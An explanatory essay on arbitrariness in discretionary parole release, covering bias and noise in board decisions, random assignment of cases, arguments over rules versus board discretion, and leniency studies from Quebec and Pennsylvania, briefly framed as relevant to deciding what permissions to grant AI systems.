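# Arbitrariness in parole release decisions, and what it implies for granting AI systems more permissions

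## How parole release works and what would make it arbitrary

Parole is release from prison before the sentence ends, on conditions that the released person must keep until it does. In some places a formula sets the release date. In others a board or a judge looks at the individual case and may grant or refuse release, which is called discretionary parole release. Thirty-five US states still have it, according to *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025), a two-part survey for the Prison Policy Initiative, an American group that campaigns to shrink the prison population. In the rest of the country, most prisoners serve determinate sentences, in which the trial judge fixes the release date and credits for good behaviour move it by predictable amounts.

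Researchers have long suspected that parole decisions depend partly on things that shouldn't matter, such as which board member hears the case, or when. This concern is now also relevant to people who build and use AI systems, who have to decide whether a system may run commands, use the internet or act without asking first. Like parole boards, they must use behavior under restrictions to predict behavior with fewer restrictions. How far to trust human discretion in these decisions depends on what "arbitrary" means and how to detect it, and the decision procedure matters a good deal to both questions.

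### From eligibility to a vote

A prisoner first has to become eligible for parole, usually by serving a set part of the sentence. In Israel, anyone sentenced to more than six months becomes eligible after serving two thirds of the sentence, according to *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which appends a translation of the statute. American rules vary more. *The Decision to Grant or Deny Parole* (Dawson, 1966), based on fieldwork in Kansas, Michigan and Wisconsin in 1956–57, reports that a Michigan prisoner became eligible after serving the minimum sentence set by the trial judge, less an allowance for good behaviour. Executive clemency was a common way to make an ineligible prisoner eligible. Kansas used it to shorten 225 sentences in 18 months, while it paroled about 750 people from the state penitentiary.

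The Kansas board's file on a prisoner contained a short description of the offence, the sentence, a list of disciplinary violations and a note of whether other authorities wanted the prisoner. In Michigan and Wisconsin, the file also included a presentence report, progress reports from prison staff and reports on therapy. Dawson points out that a change in the prisoner's attitude could therefore be a prime consideration in those two states, as it was, but not in Kansas, where the board had no information about it.

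Then there is usually a hearing, whose format varies by state. Wang finds that 28 of the 35 states offer some face-to-face meeting with the board, 11 of them mostly or always by video. In Alabama, Georgia and Texas, the applicant never appears. Four states let a single board member conduct the hearing. States have separate rules for how many members must agree. Colorado requires two out of nine, while Arkansas requires five out of seven.

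In most of America, political appointees vote on parole. The governor is involved in appointments in 34 of the 35 states (in Michigan the director of corrections appoints the board alone), and boards range from three members in Alabama to 21 in California. Georgia sets no qualifications for members. Wang, who advocates more releases, infers from all this that parole is politicised, but the counts come from statutes and board policies.

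In Israel, a judge chairs the parole panel. The Minister of Justice appoints the judge with the consent of the President of the Supreme Court, and adds two people with at least five years' experience in criminology, social work, psychology, psychiatry or education. A prison service officer also attends. Meier and colleagues write that the judge decides, after consulting the others if he or she wishes. But the statute they translate denies a vote only to the prison officer, which seems to imply that the two experts have one. If they do, it may be a mistake to attribute a parole decision to one judge's state of mind.

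The board can grant parole, refuse it or defer the decision. Of the 2,360 Israeli cases that Meier and colleagues collected, 779, about a third, were postponed for administrative reasons. An Israeli prisoner who is refused can normally apply again after six months, but must then persuade the board that circumstances have changed. Wang reports that some American states require the next hearing within a year, while Georgia allows a wait of up to eight years and California up to 15.

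A prisoner stays in prison if the board refuses or defers his application, and usually also if the board is in doubt, because the applicant bears the burden of persuasion. The Israeli board, for example, may release a prisoner only if it is convinced that he deserves release and poses no danger to the public. Ten American states have some form of presumptive parole, which reverses the burden, but most of them limit it to certain offences or records. Review can also favour refusal. Dawson found that in the 1950s officials in Kansas and Wisconsin formally reviewed grants of parole, but nobody reviewed refusals. In Israel, by contrast, both the prisoner and the Attorney General can take a decision to a panel of three district judges. A board also hears about it when someone it released commits a crime, but it doesn't find out which of the prisoners it refused would have stayed out of trouble.

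### What the decider is meant to weigh

The Israeli Release on Parole Law requires the board to consider the risk to the public, the prospects of rehabilitation and the prisoner's behaviour in prison. For this purpose it lists ten kinds of information, which Meier and colleagues sort into five groups:

- the severity of the offence, including its circumstances, the sentence and any pending indictments;
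- the criminal record, with earlier board decisions and any sentences that the President has commuted;
- behaviour in prison (work, drug use, violence, escapes) and expert opinion on it;
- a rehabilitation plan, and the views of the rehabilitation and probation services where they have given any;
- personal information, including age and marital status.

Lawyers and court staff who watch the hearings think personal information matters least. Meier and colleagues use ethnicity and gender as proxies for it, though the statute mentions neither. A refusal based on ethnicity would be hard to defend as an application of this list.

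The statute barely specifies how much weight each factor should get. The rehabilitation authority's opinion should count for more when the prisoner has served less of the sentence, but no rule sets how many prison fights outweigh a good rehabilitation plan. The list of factors is also open-ended, and in especially severe cases the board may consider damage to public trust in the justice system. American standards are even looser. Wang finds that in 24 of the 35 states, the test is roughly whether the applicant will probably obey the law. South Carolina's test includes leading "a correct life". Two conscientious boards could therefore apply the law faithfully to the same file and reach different decisions.

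Parole boards could also have good reason to apply different thresholds to different prisoners. The boards that Dawson studied demanded much more assurance from a prisoner they thought might commit an assault than from a forger who might get drunk and pass another bad cheque. So a board could properly release one prisoner and refuse another who was equally likely to reoffend.

An extraneous factor is one that influences the decision even though neither the law nor the purpose of parole makes it relevant, such as the temperature outside. Publicity is harder to classify. Dawson reports that the Wisconsin official with final authority had overruled only one grant in recent years, because the crime was notorious and the prisoner had served little time. Six states now have their boards consider whether release would diminish the seriousness of the crime or undermine respect for the law, and under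 such a rule public reaction is arguably relevant. Whether a factor is extraneous therefore depends on the statute and has to be argued for.

Arbitrariness is the degree to which the same case would have ended differently because of extraneous factors. Because the definition concerns the possible outcomes of a single case, a difference between two groups of cases can't establish arbitrariness. By Wang's count, South Carolina granted parole to 4% of applicants in 2024 and Wyoming to 76%, but the two states hold different prisoners, make them eligible under different rules and may not count hearings the same way. Wang also warns against the comparison. Two members of the same board can differ in their grant rates (the share of decided requests that end in release) because one of them mostly sits at a high-security prison. Equal grant rates don't rule out arbitrariness either, since two members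 who each release 45% may be releasing different people.

### Bias and noise

Even a decision free of extraneous factors can be wrong, and decisions can go wrong in two quite different ways. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, built the book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021) on the distinction. Bias is error that leans the same way across cases. In Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book, the picture of it is a shooting team whose shots all land close together and off the target. Noise is scatter: what Kahneman, speaking to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, calls "unwanted variability" in judgment. The two add up in a simple way:

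mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A judgment's error is the judgment minus the right answer. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Vasant Dhar, who reviewed *Noise* for the Los Angeles Review of Books, imagines two offenders who should each get five years and instead get three and seven. The errors are −2 and +2, so the bias is zero, the noise is 2 and the mean squared error is 4. The average sentence is exactly right, but one offender serves two years too many. If both had received seven years, the bias would be 2, the noise zero and the mean squared error again 4.

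Noise has three parts, and their squares add up in the same way. *Using Algorithms in Governance* (Sunstein, 2023) illustrates them with invented judges who award disability benefits. Judge Smith is generally strict and Judge Jones is generally lenient, and this difference is level noise. Judge Williams doubts claims of depression and readily accepts claims of chronic pain, while Judge Johnson does the reverse. These two may approve the same number of claims but disagree about which ones to approve, and this is stable pattern noise. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions from day to day, such as being strict when tired and lenient when cheerful.

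The meaning of "bias" varies. Dhar calls one judge's leniency a bias, which is natural English. But if some judges are lenient and others strict, the system is noisy, and it is biased only to the extent that their average decision is too lenient or too strict. Likewise, one board member's prejudice against a particular group adds to the pattern noise, but if the whole board shares it, the result is bias against that group.

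Suppose that three board members, A, B and C, each read the same 100 files alone. A grants parole in 30 cases, B in 45 and C in 60, for a mean of 45. The differences from the mean are −15, 0 and +15, and their squares average 150. The square root of 150 gives a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and this spread in severity is the board's level noise. Because the case is invented, we can also stipulate that the right number of releases is 55. The board's average is 10 too low, which is its bias. The three members' errors are −25, −10 and +5, and their squares average 250, which is the bias squared (100) plus the noise squared (150).

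The members might disagree more than those totals suggest. If B grants everyone A grants and 15 more, and C grants everyone B grants and 15 more, then all three agree on 70 files, and the outcome for the other 30 prisoners depends on which member reads the file. But A may be looking for remorse and C for a job offer. With the same totals of 30, 45 and 60, the three could fail to agree on any file. According to Dhar's summary of the book, pattern noise usually exceeds level noise. If so, grant rates are the easiest thing to count but miss the larger source of disagreement.

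The example also shows why gaps between rates need care: the same gap can be correctly described in different ways. B's rate is 15 percentage points above A's, and C's is 15 points above B's. Relative to the higher rate, A grants a third fewer than B, and B grants a quarter fewer than C. Relative to A's rate, B grants 50% more. Meier and colleagues cite an estimate from Georgia that each month less in prison raises the chance of returning within three years by 1.3 percentage points, or 4% of the average rate of 34%. A reader who mistakes the 4% for 4 percentage points will think the effect is about three times as large as estimated.

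### What chance assignment can reveal

Kahneman calls it a noise audit when several people are given the same file, as in the example. He told Nesterak that nobody needs to know the correct answer, because only the spread matters. In 1977 William Austin and Thomas Williams gave the same cases to 47 judges. The recommended sentences for one burglary ranged from 30 days plus a $100 fine to five years, according to a passage of *Noise* quoted by Econlib, an economics site. But these were paper cases, and judges may take less care when no one is going to prison.

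In real parole data, no file is judged twice. Noise also can't be seen in a single decision, as Kahneman stresses, because it is a property of many decisions. Prisoners' later conduct can't make up for the missing second judgment, because no one observes what a refused prisoner would have done outside. In the Israeli data, 36.7% of those released early later returned to prison, against 49.9% of those who served the full term. The judges may have picked the safer prisoners, or early release itself may have helped, and the raw figures fit either explanation.

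Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose a clerk draws lots to assign 1,000 requests to A and another 1,000 to C. Because the draw is unrelated to anyone's offence, record or plans, the two groups will be nearly alike, even in ways the researcher can't see. If A then grants 30% and C 60%, the gap must come from the deciders. Luck alone will also produce some difference. Two equally severe members who each grant about 45% of their cases will typically differ by about 2 points over 1,000 cases each, and by about 7 over 100 each, so a small gap in a small sample is weak evidence that one member is more severe.

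The same reasoning applies to when a case is heard. If chance sets the order of hearings, early and late cases should be alike, and a difference in grant rates between them points to the decider or the circumstances. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the Israeli prison service set the order at random, and the vans from the prisons arrived at unpredictable times. Israeli judges were found to grant more requests soon after a break, and much of the dispute over that finding is about whether the order was random enough.

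Even when cases are assigned to parole board members at random, deferrals can distort a comparison of their grant rates, because a member may put off a case instead of deciding it. Suppose two members each receive 100 cases and grant parole in 40. One refuses the other 60, while the second refuses 30 and defers 30. As shares of decided cases, their grant rates are 40% and 57%, although they released the same number of people. A careful study therefore has to follow every assigned case, including those that ended without a decision.

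If cases are assigned by lottery and members decide every case they receive, the gap between two members' grant rates is the minimum share of prisoners whose outcome depends on which of the two hears the case. If A grants 30% and C grants 60%, at least 30 in every 100 prisoners would have had a different answer from the other member, and possibly many more. A may be too strict or C too lax, and no amount of data on their decisions can show which of them is closer to the right rate.

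## Three views of what parole discretion is worth

People who agree that a prisoner's release may depend on which board member reads the file disagree about what to do. Some would replace the board's decision with fixed rules. Others think boards notice changes in a person that no rule written years earlier could anticipate. Still others would keep the boards but require them to follow guidelines, give written reasons and submit their decisions to review.

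The three views differ widely on how to judge one refusal. Bell's *A Reparative Approach to Parole-Release Decisions* describes a California prisoner, Richard Martin, who at 16 killed a man on the orders of an adult who had been raping him. He confessed to the police three weeks later. By 55 he had a clean prison record and had taken almost every rehabilitation programme on offer. The board had approved his release three times, but each approval was overturned on review. California then passed a law meant to give people who offended young a meaningful chance of release. The board refused him again, and one commissioner felt that he wasn't answering the questions with enthusiasm.

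An advocate of fixed rules would say that Martin stayed in prison because of one commissioner's impression of his manner. A defender of boards could reply that the commissioner had questioned Martin and may have noticed something real. Someone who wants to keep boards but restrain them would ask whether enthusiasm predicts anything, and whether the law allows a board to refuse parole for lack of it.

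### The case for rules

Kevin Reitz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes the most complete argument for abolishing parole release. He was the reporter, or chief drafter, when the American Law Institute revised the sentencing part of its Model Penal Code, a set of model laws for state legislatures. In a comment that The ALI Adviser published before the Institute's expected final vote in 2017, he calls parole boards "failed institutions". Reitz and Klingele (2019) explain in *Model Penal Code* that the revised Code would abolish parole release discretion.

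Reitz found no persuasive evidence that boards can tell rehabilitated prisoners from the rest, or that they predict offending better than the trial judge could at sentencing. If he is right, postponing the decision gains nothing. He also objects that boards follow no enforceable rules, often give stock reasons or none, and face no meaningful appeal. He thinks these flaws would be a reason to prefer courts even if boards and judges were equally accurate. *Life Without Parole*, a 2015 Prison Legal News investigation, puts the complaint more bluntly: "Hearsay, rumor and instinct are all fair game." Alagood (2015), in *Parole Release Hearings*, worries that loose rules of evidence let false or vindictive information into the decision.

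Incentives also bias all board members towards refusal. The public blames them for crimes committed by people they released, but nobody blames them for refusing someone who would have been harmless. Reitz adds that a single notorious crime can change a state's parole policy overnight. Two similar prisoners with hearings a few weeks apart may then get different answers for reasons unrelated to anything either of them did.

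His other arguments are less about arbitrariness. He thinks courts are better at matching punishment to the crime, and he denies that parole has restrained prison growth. He also reports that during the drafting nobody could document a parole release system, past or present, that had performed reasonably well.

Reitz would replace parole release with determinate sentences. *The Future of Parole Release* (Rhine, Petersilia and Reitz, 2017) describes how this works in Minnesota. Prisoners can earn a third off their sentence for good behaviour. Prison officials give the full credit almost routinely, and prisoners lose it only for narrowly defined misconduct.

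Some reformers would use rules for the easy cases and leave the rest to the board. Missouri has used what it calls grid release, which automatically approves people convicted of certain offences for parole at their eligibility date, without a hearing. *They Just Denied Me* (Gebriel and Ndiaye, 2026), a brief for the reform group FWD.us, recommends it to other states. *New York's Parole System Is Broken* (Dholakia, 2022), an article for the Vera Institute of Justice, cites Hawaii, which paroles almost everyone assessed as low risk.

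Hawaii's approach depends on a statistical risk tool. Its designers look for correlations between prisoners' backgrounds (such as age, employment and criminal history) and later offending, and turn these into a score. The same answers should produce the same score whoever is on duty, which removes a good deal of noise if staff score the answers alike. Rhine and colleagues warn that they don't always do so. The tool also doesn't remove bias, because, as Gebriel and Ndiaye object, arrest records partly reflect where the police look for crime. They therefore much prefer automatic release to risk scores.

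The sharpest conflict with defenders of boards is over remorse and insight. In 2025 New York proposed new rules for prisoners serving life for crimes they committed as minors. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025) at New York University supported the proposal but asked the state to delete remorse, insight and maturity of judgment from the listed signs of growth, arguing that the board can't evaluate them objectively. Bell explains that board members can't look into a prisoner's conscience, so they have to go by what the prisoner says and how. This favors articulate prisoners who understand the members' culture over those who struggle to express themselves, whatever either group feels. Bell also thinks it is wrong in principle to keep people locked up until they adopt approved attitudes.

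She proposes instead a separate rule for each prisoner. At the start of the sentence, a group including the offender, the victim and people close to both would set specific tasks, such as ten sessions of counselling about past abuse. Years later, the board would mostly check whether the prisoner had completed them. This partly answers the complaint that general rules ignore individuals, but the group still can't foresee what will happen to the prisoner in prison.

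The most direct evidence against abolishing discretionary parole release would be that boards predict reoffending better than a judge could have at sentencing, or that different board members reach much the same decisions about comparable prisoners. It would also count against abolition if it only moved the arbitrariness to another stage. Reitz acknowledges that his reform transfers discretion to the sentencing court, and judges given identical case files have recommended very different sentences. He relies on sentencing guidelines and appeals to limit this variation. Bell is less hopeful. She writes that many places that curtailed parole release went on to hold prisoners for longer, with little gain in fairness.

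### The case for judgment

Defenders of parole boards say the main reason to have them is that a sentencing judge can't know what the defendant will be like in ten years. Their argument depends on the claims that a change in the prisoner should affect the release date and that somebody has to examine the prisoner later to see whether he or she has changed.

Bell shows that several theories of punishment support the first claim, although she rejects the release criteria that follow from them. If prison is meant to rehabilitate, the board should look for the point at which more time there stops helping. If punishment is meant to communicate that the crime was wrong, it matters whether the prisoner has understood that. Even some retributivists, who think offenders deserve to suffer in proportion to their crimes, hold that punishment loses its point once a person deeply regrets and disavows the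 crime. The original Model Penal Code of 1962 gave judges and parole officials broad discretion to fit sentences to each offender's rehabilitative needs. Berman, a law professor at Ohio State University, accepts that American practice no longer follows this approach but defends it as an ideal.

Frederic Reamer spent 24 years on Rhode Island's parole board. His memoir, *On the Parole Board*, is about weighing the injury to victims against an offender's capacity to change. In a set of slides, he lists seven release criteria: the seriousness of the offence, insight, victims' testimony, criminal record, participation in programmes, prison discipline and the release plan. Insight, programmes, discipline and the release plan concern what happens after the sentence begins, so a rule that fixed the release date at sentencing would have to ignore them or rely on predictions.

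Members differ in what they make of such a list. Ruhland (2020), in *Philosophies and Decision Making in Parole Board Members*, used interviews with board members to examine how each one's philosophy of release affects the factors he or she relies on, and what the member takes those factors to mean. She draws on earlier research for three concerns that pull on members:

- Rehabilitation directs attention to conduct in prison and completed programmes.
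- Remorse is supposed to show that the prisoner has taken responsibility, and many people read its absence as a sign of danger or bad character.
- Retribution directs attention back to the crime. Ruhland quotes a 1974 study whose author concluded that members seemed to think a prisoner wasn't ready until he had suffered enough for what he did.

Suppose a prisoner has a spotless record and has finished every course, but still insists that he is innocent. A parole board member who cares most about rehabilitation might release him, while one who looks for remorse might not. A retributive member would want to know how many years he had served. Each view is a considered one, and many statutes permit all three. But the prisoner doesn't choose the member, and Ruhland warns that decisions may depend heavily on the beliefs of whoever conducts the interview. A refusal can therefore rest on a relevant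 reason and still depend on an extraneous factor, namely which member decides the case.

Defenders have a better answer to studies that infer arbitrariness from prison records. Boards usually have detailed information about prisoners, while researchers often have only a few columns of data. *The 'Focal Concerns' of Parole Board Decision-Making* (Buglar, 2016) reviews studies with conflicting findings about what boards respond to. One study found prison behaviour to be the most important variable, while another counted disciplinary reports and found no significant effect. Boards may be inconsistent, or a count of reports may be a poor measure of behaviour, since it treats a fight and a minor breach of the rules alike, while the board can read what happened.

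Buglar studied the reasons that Western Australia's board published for its decisions to release prisoners in 2013, and found a strong emphasis on change in the offender. These reasons show what the board considers a good public justification. They are weaker evidence of why its members decided as they did, because the board began publishing partly to answer hostile press coverage, and it published releases and cancellations of parole but not refusals.

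How well a board can judge whether a prisoner has changed also depends on its resources. In Arnold Ventures' *Parole Board Members Weigh In*, Jennifer Shaffer, executive director of California's board, says it employs 70 forensic psychologists to interview prisoners, study their records and report on the risk of violence. In The Marshall Project's *I Joined the Parole Board to Make a Difference* (2022), a former New York commissioner recalls driving for hours to sit behind a table for 12 hours of video interviews. The argument that boards know the person is much more persuasive for the California board than for the New York one.

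Randomly assigning cases to board members would test the missing-information defence, because hidden differences between prisoners couldn't then explain a large gap between members' grant rates. The defence would also be weaker if impressions formed at the hearing didn't predict behaviour after release. Ruhland reports that little research links expressed remorse to reoffending, and that there is no evidence for the common belief that a person's face or demeanour reveals remorse.

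### The case for structured discretion

Most parole boards use guidelines, a risk tool or some other formal instrument, but Rhine and colleagues think the boards have accepted structure mostly in appearance. The guidelines are advisory, and members can depart from them on grounds the guidelines don't mention. Some states require members to give a reason for departing, but a prisoner can't appeal on the basis that the reason is a bad one.

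Their own plan gives the board a much narrower job. The judge would decide how much punishment the crime deserves by setting a minimum term, and the board could no longer refuse parole because it thought the prisoner had served too little. In most cases the board would control only the last quarter to third of the maximum sentence. With a four-year maximum and a one-quarter limit, for example, the prisoner would become eligible for parole after three years.

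At that point the board would have to start from a presumption of release. Guidelines based on risk and readiness would set the expected release date, and the board would need credible evidence that a prisoner posed an unacceptable risk to refuse release. For higher-risk prisoners, the board could override the presumption by recording substantial reasons, but the presumption would grow stronger at each later review. Prisoners could see their files and challenge their risk scores. A separate unit would track how often members departed from the guidelines, and why. Rhine and colleagues sensibly point out that frequent departures may be due to faulty guidelines rather than misconduct by members.

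Reitz is an author of both this plan and the abolitionist comment. He and his co-authors disagree about whether parole release should exist, but they expect most states to keep it and want it to work better. They also say that their complete model has never existed in the United States, so they have no working example to answer Reitz's charge of institutional failure.

Gebriel and Ndiaye reach a similar position from the prisoners' side. They want clear criteria that a prisoner can work towards, detailed explanations when a board departs from them, and an independent body to review those explanations. They aim to limit discretion, "not to eliminate" it, since rigid guidelines and flawed risk tools can also be unjust.

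Some board members would welcome part of this. Jonathan Ogletree, a Kansas board member who also heads the international association of parole authorities, told Arnold Ventures that colleagues had lost their jobs over unpopular decisions despite following the right process. He wants a standard review instead. Shaffer finds it "very freeing" to apply a legal standard that courts can enforce, because she can tell critics to change the law.

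California's law already presumes release unless the prisoner is dangerous, and requires the board to list its reasons for a refusal. But when Bell read transcripts of hearings there, she found members dwelling on the crime, remorse and personal responsibility. In one hearing, the board wanted a man to call himself "a monster" for selling crack at 16. Bell doubts that people can set aside values that matter to them when so much is at stake. If she is right, requiring reasons may mostly lead members to describe their moral objections as risks.

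Dholakia wants New York to publish each commissioner's release rate, but an audit of those rates alone would miss pattern noise, which shows up only when several commissioners judge the same file.

Supporters of structure should reconsider if board members disagree as much under binding guidelines as without them. They should also check whether members who override a guideline do better or worse than the guideline would have. Worse results are an argument for following the guideline. If the results are better, the guideline omits something useful, and binding the board more tightly would make its decisions worse.

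### Where the views part

Everyone expects parole board members to disagree on some hard cases, so the question is how much the decision depends on who makes it. If members differ only slightly when cases are assigned at random, the defenders of boards have a strong argument, and elaborate controls are harder to justify. Large differences would favour rules or structure, but wouldn't show which of the two is better.

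Racial gaps in parole release may arise before the board sees a case, because police, courts and prison staff have already acted on it. A board that treats everyone's record alike can still pass on unfairness in those records, and replacing the board with a tool that used the same records wouldn't help much. But if members treat similar prisoners differently by race, the board is adding to the gap, and limiting its discretion could narrow the gap.

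Effects of timing and hearing order are the hardest for defenders of discretion to explain away. A prisoner's insight doesn't depend on when the board last ate, so if the order of hearings is really random, an effect of order would be arbitrary on anyone's account.

The final question is whether any alternative would make better decisions than parole boards. Showing that boards are inconsistent doesn't answer it, because a consistent rule can also be wrong. For example, refusing parole to everyone convicted of murder would treat like cases alike but keep many people in prison who would never have offended again.

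## How much depends on which board member decides

When chance decides who hears a case, information that researchers lack can't explain differences between board members. The way Quebec and Pennsylvania schedule parole hearings makes it nearly random which member hears a case, and economists have used both systems to measure how much the choice of member matters.

### Quebec

Quebec's provincial prisons hold people serving less than two years. Those serving more than six months can have a parole hearing after a third of the sentence. *Parole, Recidivism, and the Role of Supervised Transition* (Arbour and Marchand, 2022) covers 10,366 hearings from 2007 to 2015. The board had about 20 members at a time, and a clerk gave each case to whoever was available and tried to spread the week's work evenly. Members granted parole in about 46% of hearings. They could only grant or refuse parole and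 set its conditions, so deferrals are less of a problem here than in Israel.

Comparing raw grant rates would still be misleading. In the early years each member mostly covered between two and five prisons, and a few members specialised in Indigenous prisoners. Arbour and Marchand therefore start by estimating how likely parole was, given the year, the prison and whether the prisoner was Indigenous. They then score each decision against that expectation. If the expected chance was 46%, for example, a grant scores +0.54 and a refusal −0.46. A member's leniency is the average score over all of his or her cases except the one under study:

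leniency = (sum of the member's scores − score in this case) / (number of the member's cases − 1)

Without this exclusion, each decision would count toward the measure of leniency used to explain it. A member with only ten cases would look 10 percentage points more lenient just for releasing that one prisoner.

If the clerk ignored who the prisoner was, lenient and strict members should have had similar prisoners. Arbour and Marchand checked this with eight risk scores, age, type of crime and number of dependants. These traits strongly predict whether a prisoner gets parole, with an F statistic of 216 (a value near 1 means the traits jointly explain nothing). They barely predict how lenient the assigned member is, with an F statistic of 1.08. People convicted of burglary or theft got members who were stricter by half a percentage point, but with 17 comparisons, chance will often produce one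 such result.

The leniency scores run from about −0.11 to +0.12, a range of 23 percentage points. Some of this is luck, since the grant rate of a member with 100 cases will typically differ from his or her true rate by about 5 points. But a score based on a member's other cases also helps predict the next decision, which it wouldn't do if the differences were only luck. When the assigned member's score is 10 points higher, the prisoner's chance of parole is 10 to 12 points higher, depending on which other factors the calculation includes.

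That figure is an average and doesn't hold across the whole range. When Arbour and Marchand split the hearings into three equal groups by leniency, one extra point of leniency raised the chance of parole by 1.2 points in one group and 5.8 in another. So the 23-point range is a poor estimate of how differently the strictest and most lenient members would treat the same prisoners.

### Pennsylvania

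Pennsylvania holds people for longer and releases more of them on parole. Sentences average 5.6 years, prisoners get a hearing after serving at least half their sentence, and 60% get parole at the first attempt. *Parole Supervision on the Margins* (LaForest-Tucker, 2024), a preliminary draft, analyses hearings from 2005 to 2019.

Most prisoners appear before one of the nine board members, whom the governor selects for six-year terms, and one of about 20 hearing examiners, who are permanent board employees. The two interview the prisoner together but vote separately. If they disagree, a randomly selected second board member reviews the case and casts the deciding vote.

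A central scheduler assigns interviewers to prisons and dates based on their availability, workload and home region, and tries to vary the prisons they visit and the colleagues they sit with. Each prison has its own scheduler, who knows the dates but not who the interviewers will be. That scheduler assigns prisoners to dates according to when they become eligible, sometimes putting violent and non-violent offenders on separate days.

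LaForest-Tucker calculates leniency much as the Quebec study does, but compares each outcome only with others from the same prison, year and category of offender (violent or non-violent). He recalculates the scores every calendar year, in case interviewers become stricter or more lenient, and leaves out every hearing of the prisoner under study. Prisoners' recorded traits don't predict either interviewer's leniency. If prisoners were assigned to interviewers at random, a relationship at least as strong as the one he found would appear about a third of the time.

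He finds that lenient board members are 10 percentage points more likely to release a prisoner than strict ones. For hearing examiners, the gap is 12 points. Since the examiners are ordinary employees and differ at least as much as the governor's appointees, political appointment can't be the whole explanation. Neither study was designed to explain why members differ, for example because of training, philosophy or race.

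If a strict board member releases 55 of 100 similar prisoners, a lenient member would release about 65, so at least ten of the prisoners would have had a different outcome under the other member. A prisoner can also get both a strict examiner and a strict board member at the same hearing. If their effects add up, as LaForest-Tucker's model assumes, about 20 outcomes in 100 depend on whether both interviewers are strict or both are lenient. This agrees with his separate estimate that about a fifth of prisoners have records for which the choice of interviewers could change the outcome.

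A prisoner who is refused parole but would have got it from more lenient interviewers spends about ten more months in prison on average. Review hearings have newly assigned interviewers, who grant parole 55% of the time, so the first refusal is often temporary.

These differences exist even though Pennsylvania gives its interviewers a scoring instrument that takes account of risk and behaviour in prison. The instrument recommends parole for 84% of prisoners at their first hearing, and the interviewers release only 68% of the people it recommends. An advisory guideline evidently leaves room for large differences between members, which gives some support to the case for binding guidelines. But the study doesn't compare this board with a Pennsylvania board that lacked the instrument, so it can't show how much the instrument helps.

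### Disagreement that grant rates miss

Ten outcomes in 100 is only the minimum, since the two members may also disagree about whom to release. Suppose that they agree on releasing only 45 prisoners. The strict member then releases ten people whom the lenient one would refuse, and the lenient member releases 20 whom the strict one would refuse. Now 30 outcomes depend on who hears the case, although the grant rates are still 55% and 65%. In general:

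number of different outcomes = first member's releases + second member's releases − 2 × releases they share

Suppose two board members consider the same 100 prisoners, and one would release 55 while the other would release 65. The number of prisoners whose release depends on which member decides can be anything from 10 to 80. If each member would release 60 prisoners but only 50 of those are the same people, the number is 20.

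Both studies estimate the effects of parole using methods that assume a lenient member is at least as likely as a strict one to release any given prisoner. To test this assumption, both studies check whether members with high leniency scores release more people within each of several groups. Those members do, for violent, drug and property offenders alike. It is therefore unlikely that the average gaps between members hide a split in which some are generally strict on violence and lenient on drugs while others are the reverse.

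But board members differ more about some groups than others. In Pennsylvania, a board member whose leniency score is 10 points higher raises a violent offender's chance of parole by about 12 points and a drug offender's by less than 4. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about violent offenders. Members could also disagree about individuals within a group without affecting these results.

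Pennsylvania's separate votes could measure this directly. Two people judge the same prisoner at the same hearing, which is close to the noise audit that Kahneman recommends. The share of hearings where they vote differently would be a better guide to total disagreement than any gap in grant rates, although interviewing the prisoner together may make them agree more. LaForest-Tucker bases his leniency measures on final outcomes rather than the separate votes.

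### Whether the assignment is random enough

Panels complicate the inference because a single member doesn't always control the decision. In Quebec, two members may hear cases involving violence or domestic abuse. When Arbour and Marchand added the second member's leniency to their analysis, it was only weakly related to the decision and didn't change their results.

In Pennsylvania, members probably differ more in how they vote than the 10-point gap in outcomes suggests, because an interviewer's vote decides a panel's outcome only if the other interviewer and the tie-breaker would disagree. If those two each favoured release 60% of the time, independently, they would disagree in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and a 10-point gap in outcomes would require a gap of about 20 points in votes. This is only an illustration, since votes on the same file aren't independent.

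Some Pennsylvania cases follow other rules. A single examiner can decide the case of a well-behaved non-violent prisoner, while releasing someone convicted of homicide or a sex crime requires a majority of the full board. LaForest-Tucker uses these hearings to calculate leniency but leaves them out of his main analysis. He reports similar results when he includes them.

Waived hearings are a bigger limitation in Quebec, where about half of eligible prisoners give up their right to one. Many have a reason to waive, because a prisoner who does so normally goes free after two thirds of the sentence with no conditions, while a parolee has to obey conditions until the sentence ends. Arbour, Lacroix and Marchand (2023) found in *Libération conditionnelle, réinsertion sociale et récidive criminelle* that 16% of prisoners with the lowest risk scores waived the hearing, compared with 77% of those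 with the highest.

If prisoners waived their hearings after learning that they had a strict member, their choices would undermine the comparison between members. But the clerk assigns a member only after a prisoner seeks a hearing, so prisoners have little opportunity to do this. If many withdrew late, strict and lenient members would probably also end up with different kinds of prisoners, and the check on recorded traits found no such pattern. Waivers mainly limit which prisoners the findings cover. A 10-point gap between two members changes ten outcomes per 100 hearings, but only about five per 100 eligible prisoners, because about half of them have hearings.

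At both boards, availability and geography affect who hears which case, so both studies have to assume that assignment is as good as random once they account for the prison and the year. This assumption is more convincing for Pennsylvania, where LaForest-Tucker compares hearings within the same prison in the same year. Arbour and Marchand adjust for prison and year separately, so if one prison began receiving more dangerous people while a particular member was covering it, that member could look stricter than he or she was. Video hearings later removed the tie between members and prisons. In both places, prisoners' recorded traits look balanced across members, and it is hard to see how a scheduler would have matched prisoners to members on unrecorded ones.

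The list of commissioners' raw release rates that Dholakia wants New York to publish would lack these adjustments. It would be much more useful if New York also published how it assigned cases to commissioners.

### Prisoners released only because of a lenient member

A difference in leniency doesn't show which board member is right, but the later records of prisoners who get parole only from lenient members offer some evidence. Both studies estimate what happens to these prisoners by comparing whole caseloads, which doesn't require identifying them individually. Suppose a strict and a lenient member each hear 1,000 similar cases, and the lenient one releases 100 more people. If nine fewer people from the lenient member's caseload later reoffend, release lowered those 100 people's chance of reoffending by 9 percentage points on average.

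This calculation rests on the questionable assumption that a member affects later crime only by granting or refusing parole. The same member also sets the conditions of parole. About three quarters of Quebec's parolees had to stay in a halfway house, where they could get therapy and help finding work. Arbour and Marchand acknowledge that they can't tell whether early release or the accompanying help produces their results.

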